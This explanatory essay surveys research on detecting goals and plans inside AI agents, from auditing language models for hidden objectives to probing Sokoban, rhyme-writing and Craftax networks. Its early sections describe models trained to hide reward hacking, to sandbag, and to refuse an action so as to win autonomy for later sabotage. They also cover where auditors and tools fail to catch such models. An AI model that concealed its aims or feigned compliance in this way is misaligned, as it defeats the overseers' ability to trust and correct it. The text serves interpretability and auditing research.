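Now suppose the agent actually wants to keep the key, and has found that people let it out of the room if it says it is leaving. It writes the same plan, every step works, it carries out each one, and it would follow an edited plan too. The tests on the steps would not reveal its aim, because the plan omits only the top-level goal of keeping the key.

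In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model conceals. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored (reward hacking), then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

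Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later version in which AI agents took the auditors' place. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which extract information from its activations. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often because it settled on an early guess and stuck with it. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.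 (Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results.)

In one example, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. But a habit like this is at most a subgoal, and an auditor has to identify the hidden goal to win the game.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model. When it could only converse with the model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It has a second model write many different openings, which the model under investigation continues as plain text. This tool uses only the model's outputs, yet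 it did better than every tool that examines the model's internals.

Models were much harder to investigate if they had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The investigator identified only 22% of these on average, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator also didn't always follow up on useful evidence. One model secretly wrote code that gave the expected answers to particular test cases instead of solving the problem. An interpretability tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

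*AuditBench* also describes an exercise in which looking only at the model's inputs and outputs wasn't enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns models that deliberately do worse than they can. This can be harder to spot than flattery, which shows up in ordinary replies, because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. In the paper's trial round, auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging.

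A model's written reasoning sometimes includes its hidden aim. For example, a model that Anthropic trained as a saboteur refused to carry out an unauthorised deployment, and wrote in its reasoning that refusing might build trust and give it more autonomy for sabotage later. Someone who saw only the refusal would have thought the model was following the rules.

In all these exercises, researchers planted the behaviour, so they could check the auditors' answers. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. In an audit of an ordinary model, nobody knows the answers in advance, so auditors who find no such behaviour can't be sure the model has none.

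## Plans found inside trained networks

An agent's actions and written plans cannot settle whether it treats opening the door as a separate task, so researchers have to look inside the network that chooses the actions. They have found plans there in a few cases, mostly in networks solving box-pushing puzzles or writing rhyming couplets. In both, they know roughly what a plan would have to contain, so they know what to search for among the network's thousands of numbers.

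### Reading a fact from activations

The basic tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. They run the network many times, record its activations and label each recording with the correct answer. A linear probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. Given activations $g$, it computes the scores $l_k = w_k \cdot g$ and picks the answer with the highest score.

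A successful probe may be computing the answer from other information in the activations instead of reading out a plan. Suppose the robot in the locked room fetches the key whenever the key is on the table, and a probe predicts this from the robot's activations. The probe may only be detecting the key in the camera image. To check for this, researchers train a second probe, the *baseline*, on the raw observation. If the baseline predicts just as well, the first probe's success is not evidence of a plan.

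Even information a network has worked out may have no effect on what it does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but the task requires no planning. Similarly, a network running policy A might keep track of whether the window is open. A probe could read this, although none of the robot's actions depend on it.

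An *intervention* can show whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations and watch what happens to the behaviour. They may set some activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from another run (patching) or add a vector to them (steering). If they add the probe's own vector $w_k$, the score for answer $k$ becomes

$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = l_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2,$$

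so the probe is bound to read $k$ more strongly than before. Whether the behaviour changes to match depends on the rest of the network. Since any large disturbance can change behaviour somehow, researchers also try random vectors of about the same size.

### A Sokoban agent's map of its own future

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. It had no built-in planning module or model of how the game works. Its network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers per square. The network runs through all three layers three times (three *ticks*) before each move.

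Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would store two concepts for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

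The probes did far better than baselines that received the raw board. Most of the probes used only the 32 numbers for the square in question. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the baselines considerably but hardly helped these probes, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at that square.

When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over several ticks, some forwards from a box and some backwards from a target. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down into a corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided this. Such examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, although the researchers picked them by eye from levels built to make plans easy to see.

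They also forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During this time, the decoded plan matched the agent's later actions more and more closely. This shows that the agent was settling on a route, though not necessarily a better one. But in snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to solve more levels with extra thinking time at about the point where the probes began to work well.

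For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these levels to bring each set to 200. They then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to a square at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent still solved the level and took the long route.

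| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and for the agent's route their success varied widely from one vector to the next (standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points). Perhaps disturbing the squares on the short path is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The third layer therefore provides the strongest evidence for box plans, because random vectors almost never worked there.

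### How the network builds a route

Bush and colleagues observed that routes grew from both ends but did not identify what made them grow. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the weights of a separately trained network of the same design. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. They inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. These channels can be read without a probe.

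A *kernel* is a small grid of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square, so that each square's next value depends on its neighbours. The kernels between path channels build a route as follows:

1. *Start.* Weights that read the board activate path channels on squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. *Extend.* If a box is due to move right from a square, a forward kernel marks the next square to the right. A backward kernel works from the target and marks the square to the left. Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes go straight where they can.
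3. *Stop.* Targets and obstacles contribute negative values, which keep the route from running on.
4. *Prune.* If a route has run into an obstacle, the same kernels carry the negative value back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
5. *Choose.* Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Some path channels store moves for the distant future. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over. Without such channels, step 5 would erase one of the two moves.

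To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. They also used their account of the kernels to change the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4 to keep longer routes stable, the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

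They conclude that the earlier probes had found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their measurements support this for the agent's own route. Changing the agent-movement channels produced the intended action in 53.2% of cases, and the corresponding probe managed 20.7%. For box routes, the gap was only 86.3% to 82.5%. (Bush and colleagues' higher success rates for the agent's route come from a different test, in which they kept intervening throughout a specially designed level.)

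Taufeeque and colleagues regard their network as the first clear example of an agent with a mesa-objective, a goal that it uses in its own internal search. High activation on a path works somewhat like a score, which spreads from targets and obstacles and determines which route is chosen. Training penalised every step, and the agent favours short routes, but the activations don't record a route's length, so searching them for a stored preference for short routes wouldn't reveal one. Kernels extend a route by only a few squares per tick, so a short route usually connects box and target first.

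### Backward search without a hierarchy of tasks

The backward kernels do something close to goal regression. In a corridor with squares numbered from left to right and a target on square 5, regressing "box on 5" through a push to the right gives three conditions: the box is on 4, the agent is on 3, and 5 is free. A backward kernel marks square 4 in a "right" channel, which corresponds to the first condition. The network handles obstacles through negative values, and other channels contain the agent's route. The network therefore represents much of what regression would produce, but spreads it over the board and works on several boxes at once.

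An inspector can also recover something like causal links from the map. Each push puts the box in position for the next, so following the arrows from a box shows which target it is heading for. But neither Sokoban study found a label tying a push to its target, as a BDI agent's intention would, or anything corresponding to a named task such as "clear the corridor". Where routes cross, the inspector has to work out which arrow belongs to which box.

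Pruning somewhat resembles a rule for dropping subgoals, since the network erases steps that lead into a wall. But such a rule should also remove a subgoal when its parent goal is gone, and neither study establishes that this happens. One could test this in Sokoban by deleting a target halfway through a level and checking whether the planned route to it fades.

### Subgoals that a model infers from others

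Researchers decoded moves in Sokoban, but Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for the subgoal that a series of moves serves. They used sequence models, which, like language models, learn to predict the next item in a sequence. Here the sequences recorded the observations and actions of agents that had to visit coloured squares in a set order. In the grid version, each subgoal was to visit a pair of colours in succession. There were four such pairs, and each training task combined three of them. The data contained no labels for goals or subgoals.

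In a six-layer model, a linear probe identified the current subgoal correctly about 30% of the time in the early layers, rising sharply to about 50% roughly halfway through. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, since there were four equally common subgoals. Even a perfect observer couldn't reach 100%, because an agent's first steps may fit several destinations, and the probe's confidence in the correct subgoal grew as the agent moved. The model had in effect learned goal recognition, because knowing where an agent is heading makes its next action easier to predict.

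To test whether these states could guide action, the researchers trained a *controller* for each subgoal, a linear map $U$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer to $e + Ue$. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the models completed longer tasks with a high success rate. In the grid, the training tasks had three subgoals, and the new task had six, in an order the model had never seen. The controllers worked best in the middle of the model, although the subgoal remained readable up to the last layers.

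This is weaker evidence of use than the Sokoban interventions, because Kobayashi and colleagues trained their controllers to produce the right actions, whereas Bush and colleagues steered with vectors they had trained only to predict. The result shows that a small change is enough to make the model pursue a given subgoal, but not that the model was using the same internal state before anyone intervened.

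They then removed the labels. A second network, the *metacontroller*, read a whole recorded sequence, including future steps, and learned to choose controllers that made the recorded actions easier to predict. A gate determined whether it kept the current controller or switched. After training, the gate stayed almost shut except when the agent moved on to its next subgoal. When the researchers trained both networks together instead of freezing the first one, the metacontroller usually switched just once, at the start. So the divisions between subgoals seem to depend on what the first network had already learned.

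The controllers it found had a modest effect. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the researchers took the internal code active when the robot went to a particular colour and inserted it in the middle of other runs. The robot then reached that colour in 36% of cases, up from 23%. For two colours that never appeared in that order in the training data, success rose from 10% to 24%. The system also mastered long tasks when it learned over these codes instead of single actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on those tasks because random actions succeeded only about once in a million attempts.

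These stretches of behaviour are the closest match so far to the tasks in an HTN. A metacontroller might also provide evidence of a subtask like *open-up*, which leaves no trace in the actions. But the boundaries appeared in the added network, which had access to future steps, and the agents in the data had in fact followed a list of subgoals. The codes also had no names until researchers matched them to colours. There was only one layer of subgoals, and no state linked "go to blue" to the larger task it was part of.

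### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts the second line of a couplet, although it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and could wait until the end of the line to find one. They broke the model's activations down into millions of *features*, each of which ideally responds to one concept. When the model had read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. It then wrote a line ending in "like a starving rabbit".

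When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the plan?*). *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 25 poems, injecting the features for another word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems, so either their tools missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

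The words before the rhyme are the means of reaching it. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count something as planning only if it meets two conditions. An internal representation of the target must cause the model to produce it (*forward planning*), and it must also cause the model to write words that lead up to it (*backward planning*). Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. In the Qwen-3 family, only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose correctly. When they switched off its features for "accountant" and similar words, it chose "an" less often. Smaller models often got "an" wrong but improved when they amplified the same features.

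Couplets were harder for these models. Hanna and Ameisen swapped features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, which got the larger models to rhyme with a new sound in up to about 40% of cases. The rest of the second line changed too, but its new wording made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old wording had. In most cases, the model started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the end of a line of verse caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. This process is closer to a reactive rule than to a means-end hierarchy.

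Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model complete them again. In every model, the new last word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording led up to the rhyme to some extent. They could also change the rhyme by steering the model at the last word of the first line. But that word determines the rhyme, so steering there would also change the rhyme in a model that only looks back at the word later.

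### A rhyme that is present but unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two possibilities by comparing the last word with the line break after it. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, at all layers together, and counted how many second lines switched to that rhyme:

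| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 completions of only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast is large. All three models have information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relies on it there, while the other two keep using the last word. Someone using only a probe would have concluded that all three had stored a plan for the next line. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced the transfer of rhyme information to five *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Patching only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break still redirected the rhyme in 57% of cases.

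Interventions can mislead as well. In September 2026, Jacopin reported tests on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected features for a rhyme word at the line break, one model used that word in almost every line, but as the *first* word. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word. The intervention strongly affected the next token but left the poem's original rhyme unchanged, so counting only how often the injected word appeared would have made the intervention look successful.

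Jacopin also patched the whole state at the line break in one of these models, Gemma 2 2B, so the result wouldn't depend on finding the right features. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are weak evidence about today's much larger models, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size.

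### Concepts that researchers had to guess

Bush and colleagues chose their two Sokoban concepts before they trained any probes. They reasoned that a push affects only nearby squares, so a plan would probably consist of facts about individual squares. Hanna and Ameisen, like Ma and Rui, knew that a couplet's plan would concern its last word. Kobayashi and colleagues' first probes used subgoal labels from the game itself. The metacontroller needed no labels, but the researchers checked its divisions against the true subgoals. Taufeeque and colleagues guessed least, because they read through all 96 channels, but they found no pattern in 21 of them.

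Like goal recognisers, probes can therefore only test for candidates that someone has listed. In the locked room, an inspector might train probes for "will fetch the key next" and "will leave by the door". If both probes failed, the robot might have no plan, or might plan in other terms, such as which parts of the room to pass through. A capable agent may also have no plan that probes can decode, as researchers found with one trained to play the game Craftax.

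Patching requires fewer guesses, because the inspector doesn't need to know which concepts the network uses to represent each purpose. The inspector could record the activations of a robot that is fetching the key to hang it up, and copy them into one that is fetching the key to leave. If the second robot then walks to the hook, the copied activations carried the difference between the two purposes. But the inspector still has to find two runs that differ in little besides purpose, and must already know why each robot was fetching the key.

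## Goals that are nowhere represented

When probes find no subgoals in a capable agent, either the agent has none or the probes missed them. One argument for the second explanation is that a system can't keep bringing about distant results unless it plans, so its subgoals must be inside it somewhere. If the argument is sound, an inspector who finds no subgoals should keep looking.

The answer also affects how much of the agent's behavior an inspector can predict. *Behavior versus structure* points out that a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system with the internal structure of an agent will behave like one on those inputs too.

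### Does competence require planning?

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asks whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states is very likely to contain a world model and a search process. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes a small team's attempt to turn this idea into a theorem. It adds a third part, a representation of what the agent values. The team didn't reach a conjecture, because most of the terms still lacked definitions.

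To get from competence to a hierarchy of subgoals, the argument needs four steps:

1. A system that reaches the same end from many starting points, despite disturbances, must respond to how its world works.
2. It can't do this by storing the right response to every situation, because the list would be too long.
3. The compact alternative is to predict what actions will do and search for ones that lead to the goal.
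4. Over long distances, a search is affordable only if it breaks the problem into smaller ones, and these are the subgoals.

The first step depends on how much the surroundings vary. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses a flaw in the Linux kernel to take over many other machines. The computer has far-reaching effects without a world model or a planner. Another commenter replies that this isn't robust, because the attack works only until someone patches the flaw.

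The second step is sound for large worlds. A table that lists a response to every possible history of observations grows exponentially with time, so *Towards a formalization* proposes to exclude such tables by limiting the length of a system's description. But only 17 situations can arise in the locked room, so a table with 17 rows would cover them all.

The third step is weaker, because a short rule can sometimes replace both the table and the planner. For example, a walker with no map can get through any loop-free maze by keeping to the left wall. Even a system that models and plans may not have separate parts for modeling and planning. Another comment on Wentworth's post describes an agent that keeps adjusting its plan against newly sampled world models, so its overall beliefs are never stored anywhere.

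The fourth step explains why the General Problem Solver set up subgoals, but it applies only during a search. If somebody searches in advance and stores the results, the subgoals don't have to be stored with them.

### Compiling the goals away

*Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) describes Gapps, a programming language built on this idea. Planning was too slow for a robot that had to react many times a second. The programmer therefore writes goals and rules for reducing them to simpler goals, and a compiler turns these into a circuit that reacts within a fixed time.

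Gapps has three basic kinds of goal: to perform an action (*do*), to make something true (*ach*, for achieve) and to keep something true (*maint*, for maintain). For the door route, the rules might be:

```
ach(outside)   → if door-open then do(walk-out)    else ach(door-open)
ach(door-open) → if has-key   then do(unlock-door) else ach(has-key)
ach(has-key)   → do(fetch-key)
```

Each rule means that any action leading to the goal on the right also leads to the goal on the left. The compiler replaces every goal with a list of conditions and actions:

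1. For *ach(has-key)*, the list has one entry: in any situation, fetch the key.
2. For *ach(door-open)*, the compiler adds the test from the second rule. If the robot has the key, unlock the door. If it doesn't, fetch the key.
3. For *ach(outside)*, it adds the test from the first rule. If the door is open, walk out. If the door is shut and the robot has the key, unlock it. If the door is shut and the robot doesn't have the key, fetch the key.

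The circuit checks the conditions in the last list and outputs the action for the first one that holds. This is policy A. The hierarchy was explicit in the source file, but the running robot has only three tests and three actions. It still checks whether the door is open and whether it has the key, but these are now facts about the present situation, and *outside* no longer appears.

The same method can handle priorities. In one of Kaelbling's examples, a robot should avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and, if possible, not bother people. It normally pushes the block itself, but if the block is in a corner, where pushing would mean hitting a wall, it asks a person to move it. The compiler has already put the conditions in order, and the robot carries out the first action whose condition holds. It doesn't weigh one goal against another, though an observer would naturally say that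 it does.

Compilation can also produce actions that look purposeful but aren't. Suppose the programmer adds a second rule for *ach(outside)* that says to climb out if the window is open and otherwise to open it. The compiler pools the entries from both rules and tests them in an arbitrary fixed order. If the entry for opening a shut window happens to come first and the entry for climbing out comes last, the robot opens the window, fetches the key, unlocks the door and walks out. An observer might conclude that the robot had a separate goal of opening the window. Gapps allows the robot to open it because an action only has to be consistent with eventually reaching the goal. Kaelbling concedes that this definition may seem too weak, but found no good general way to define progress.

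A defender of the argument can reply that the programmer did the planning. Readers of Wentworth's post make much the same point about a virus that somebody designed. This reply supports a weaker claim, that there is planning either in the system or in whatever produced it. But that claim doesn't help someone who can inspect only the running robot.

The counterexample is limited because it depends on the programmer knowing the goal in advance. Kaelbling also shows how to give a Gapps robot a standing goal of following orders, with rules for each kind of command, and how to connect it to a planner. Such a robot has to store the current order or plan, so an inspector could find it. Size is also a problem. Kaelbling rejects a rival method that generates plans for every possible starting situation, because the results are too large for practical use.

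### An agent with reflexes for goals

Kaelbling removed the goals deliberately, but training can also produce an agent in which researchers can't find any. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush studied an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player must survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements. Bush, who had led the first Sokoban study, chose the game because it seemed likely to encourage long-term planning towards different goals. The agent was a transformer network with about 5 million parameters, trained for 1 billion steps.

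Bush trained linear probes to read goals the agent might be pursuing, such as the next item or achievement. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes given the raw observation, because what the agent sees and carries often makes the best next action clear. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations also didn't make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

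The evidence for this is only suggestive. If the current goal follows directly from the observation, a baseline will predict it equally well whether or not the network computes it. Steering can also fail even when the network has a plan. In one of the Sokoban networks, for example, probe vectors redirected the agent much less often than changes to the path channels did.

Bush then looked for goals in the weights:

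1. Retrain a copy of the agent for 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Graft only those weights onto the original agent, and measure its average reward under the new scheme over 1,000 episodes.

Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of the original agent's 5 million weights with those of a retrained copy was enough for it to do as well as the copy. With 1% of its weights replaced, the agent hunted cows, crafted torches or built bridges across water, depending on which retrained copy the weights came from.

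Bush interprets these results as evidence of "goal-conditioned reflexes". On this reading, certain situations trigger habits associated with a goal, and retraining makes some habits stronger. Suppose a robot in the locked room has two reflexes when it holds the key, a strong one to unlock the door and a weak one to hang the key up. A small change to the weights could make the second reflex the stronger one. The robot would then hang the key up, although no part of it represents *key-on-hook*. If someone put the key in a drawer, the robot wouldn't work out that it had to take the key out before hanging it up.

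Bush calls the weight experiments inconclusive. The grafted weights might evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, in which case the agent's goals would be in its weights rather than its activations. But each set of weights seems to be specific to one goal, and Bush found no common mechanism that could be directed at an arbitrary goal. Agents built on language models might be easier to redirect, since they may have learned from text about almost any goal someone would want to give them.

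Retraining made the changes that Bush transplanted, so it is also unclear whether the weights served cow-hunting from the start or gained that role through retraining. The scores alone can't distinguish a stronger reflex from a new plan. A better test would start the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it had to take several preparatory steps before reaching a cow.

### What competence does guarantee

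A defender of the argument might settle for showing that capable agents contain a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns that researchers use this term loosely, for anything from a predictor of the environment to a model that generates both observations and actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use it precisely. For them, a world model is an estimate, with limited error, of the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another. They prove that anyone can recover such a model from the behaviour of a sufficiently competent agent, whatever its architecture, under these conditions:

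- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change. Some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other.
- The agent sees the full state, receives its goal as an input and doesn't choose at random.
- The goals include sequences of up to $n$ steps, with $n$ greater than 1, and choices between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible.

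The locked room breaks the first condition, because the robot can't come back in or take the key off the hook. So imagine a practice lock that resets itself and opens on 70% of attempts. The inspector gives the robot a choice between two goals. It can press a red button and then open the lock on at most $k$ of its next ten attempts, or press a blue button and then open it on more than $k$. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. With $k = 6$, the blue goal has a probability of 0.65, so the robot presses blue. With $k = 7$, the red goal has a probability of 0.62, so it presses red. The inspector sees the robot change from blue to red at seven out of ten and estimates that the lock opens 70% of the time.

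The error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The average error was low even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

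Two later papers change the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise or can't see the whole state, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. At one half or above, an agent could answer every question with a coin toss and reveal nothing. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect agent that looks only at the current state can't keep satisfying the last condition as goals get longer. The paper therefore checks an agent's model one transition at a time. This may be enough in practice, since a task on a website can depend on a few crucial steps such as logging in. For transitions that don't pass the check, a model built from the agent's behaviour may be substantially wrong.

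None of this shows that the agent has a hierarchy of goals. In the theorem, the tester supplies the goals and uses the agent's responses to work out how the world behaves, whereas an inspector is trying to find the goals. The theorem also doesn't cover policy A or the Craftax agent, because neither receives its goal as an input. It doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action either, and Richens and colleagues prove that these agents can be optimal without revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities.

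Even an agent that passes the test may not plan. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. The only reasoning needed is to decide which goal is more likely to succeed. A programmer could do that arithmetic in advance and write a single rule for the practice lock, "press blue if $k$ is below 7, and red otherwise". An inspector could recover the 70% from this rule, although it involves no search or subgoals. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

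An inspector could still use a recovered world model to work out which subgoals would serve any candidate goal, because the model is like the locked room's table of actions with probabilities added.

### When the same behaviour fits two models

The theorem requires an agent that responds to many goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that pursues a single goal, and ask what an observer can predict about the agent's behaviour when the agent's surroundings change. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses the action that is best according to this model. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the familiar setting.

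In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two different causal models fit everything an observer has seen. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Working through the two models gives these chances of a good outcome:

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
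|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

The system has always preferred treatment B. For the new patients, it will keep choosing B if it has learned the first model and switch to A if it has learned the second. No amount of data from ordinary patients can show which it has learned.

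Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision an agent might make in new circumstances. The condition is easier to meet if those circumstances were already common in the familiar setting. Observing the agent in several settings also helps. But if the agent learns only that part of its world has changed in some unknown way, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent has learned a substitute for the intended goal and nobody knows how closely the two are related.

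These results are consistent with the theorem about world models, and all three authors also worked on that paper. Richens and colleagues vary the goal within a fixed world, while Bellot and colleagues study a fixed goal across different worlds. The limits Bellot and colleagues find apply even to an agent that has a model and a goal and makes the best use of both. If the agent might instead be a collection of reflexes, an inspector has to allow for even more possible behaviours.

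### A pattern or a state

Whether the Gapps robot and the Craftax agent have goals depends partly on what a goal is. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two views of belief, and the same division applies to goals. For a realist, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which an observer can often make a good guess. For an interpretationist, it is more like having style or talent.

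Bellot and colleagues illustrate Dennett's intentional stance with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description can help people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, even if nothing in a bear's brain corresponds to that belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* presents a version of the realist view in which beliefs and desires are sentences in an inner language. A sentence is a desire, or in the "desire-box" as philosophers say, because of how the system uses it. The box matters because, as the encyclopedia notes in its discussion of belief, one person may hope for what another doubts or fears. So an inspector who finds an internal state that means "the door is open" still has to show whether the system treats it as a fact or as an aim.

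On the pattern view, the Gapps robot wants to get outside and fetches the key in order to open the door. This description correctly predicts that the robot will ignore the key if the door is already open. But it wrongly predicts that a robot with only the three door rules will use the window if the key is missing. That robot will keep trying to fetch the key. The inspector should therefore specify when the attributed goal predicts the robot's behavior well. On the state view, the running robot has no goal, only tests for facts. This is true, but the robot can still get outside by following its rules.

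The Craftax agent is harder to describe on either view. It plays as if it wanted the achievements, so an interpretationist can attribute those goals to it. But to say that it gathers a material *for the sake of* a tool, an inspector would need to give it the tool and see whether it stops gathering. Bush doesn't report such a test. A realist can report only that probes found no internal state for the goals on Bush's list, and that small sets of weights can strengthen particular behaviours. Those weights stay the same whatever the agent is doing, so even if they encode goals, a realist can't tell from them which goal it is currently pursuing.

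## Telling a means from an end

An inspector could find out whether the Craftax agent gathers materials for the sake of a tool by giving it the tool and seeing whether it stops gathering them. This is an example of the *removal test*, which says that an agent holds one goal as a means to another if it stops pursuing the first once someone removes the second, or once the agent can reach the second by another route.

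In the locked room, the inspector could cancel the errand, carry the robot outside or open the door. A robot that seeks the key only to leave should stop seeking it in all three cases, much as some BDI programs delete a subgoal along with its parent. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention relies on the same idea.

The agent has to know about the change. A robot that hasn't noticed the open door will still go for the key, whether it wants the key as an end or only as a means of opening the door.

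### Two ends, a stockpile and a habit

Suppose the window is nailed shut and the robot needs the key both to open the door and to hang on the hook. If someone opens the door, the robot still fetches the key to hang it up. If someone hangs a spare key on the hook, the robot still fetches the first one to open the door. An inspector who removes one end at a time would wrongly conclude that fetching the key isn't a means to either.

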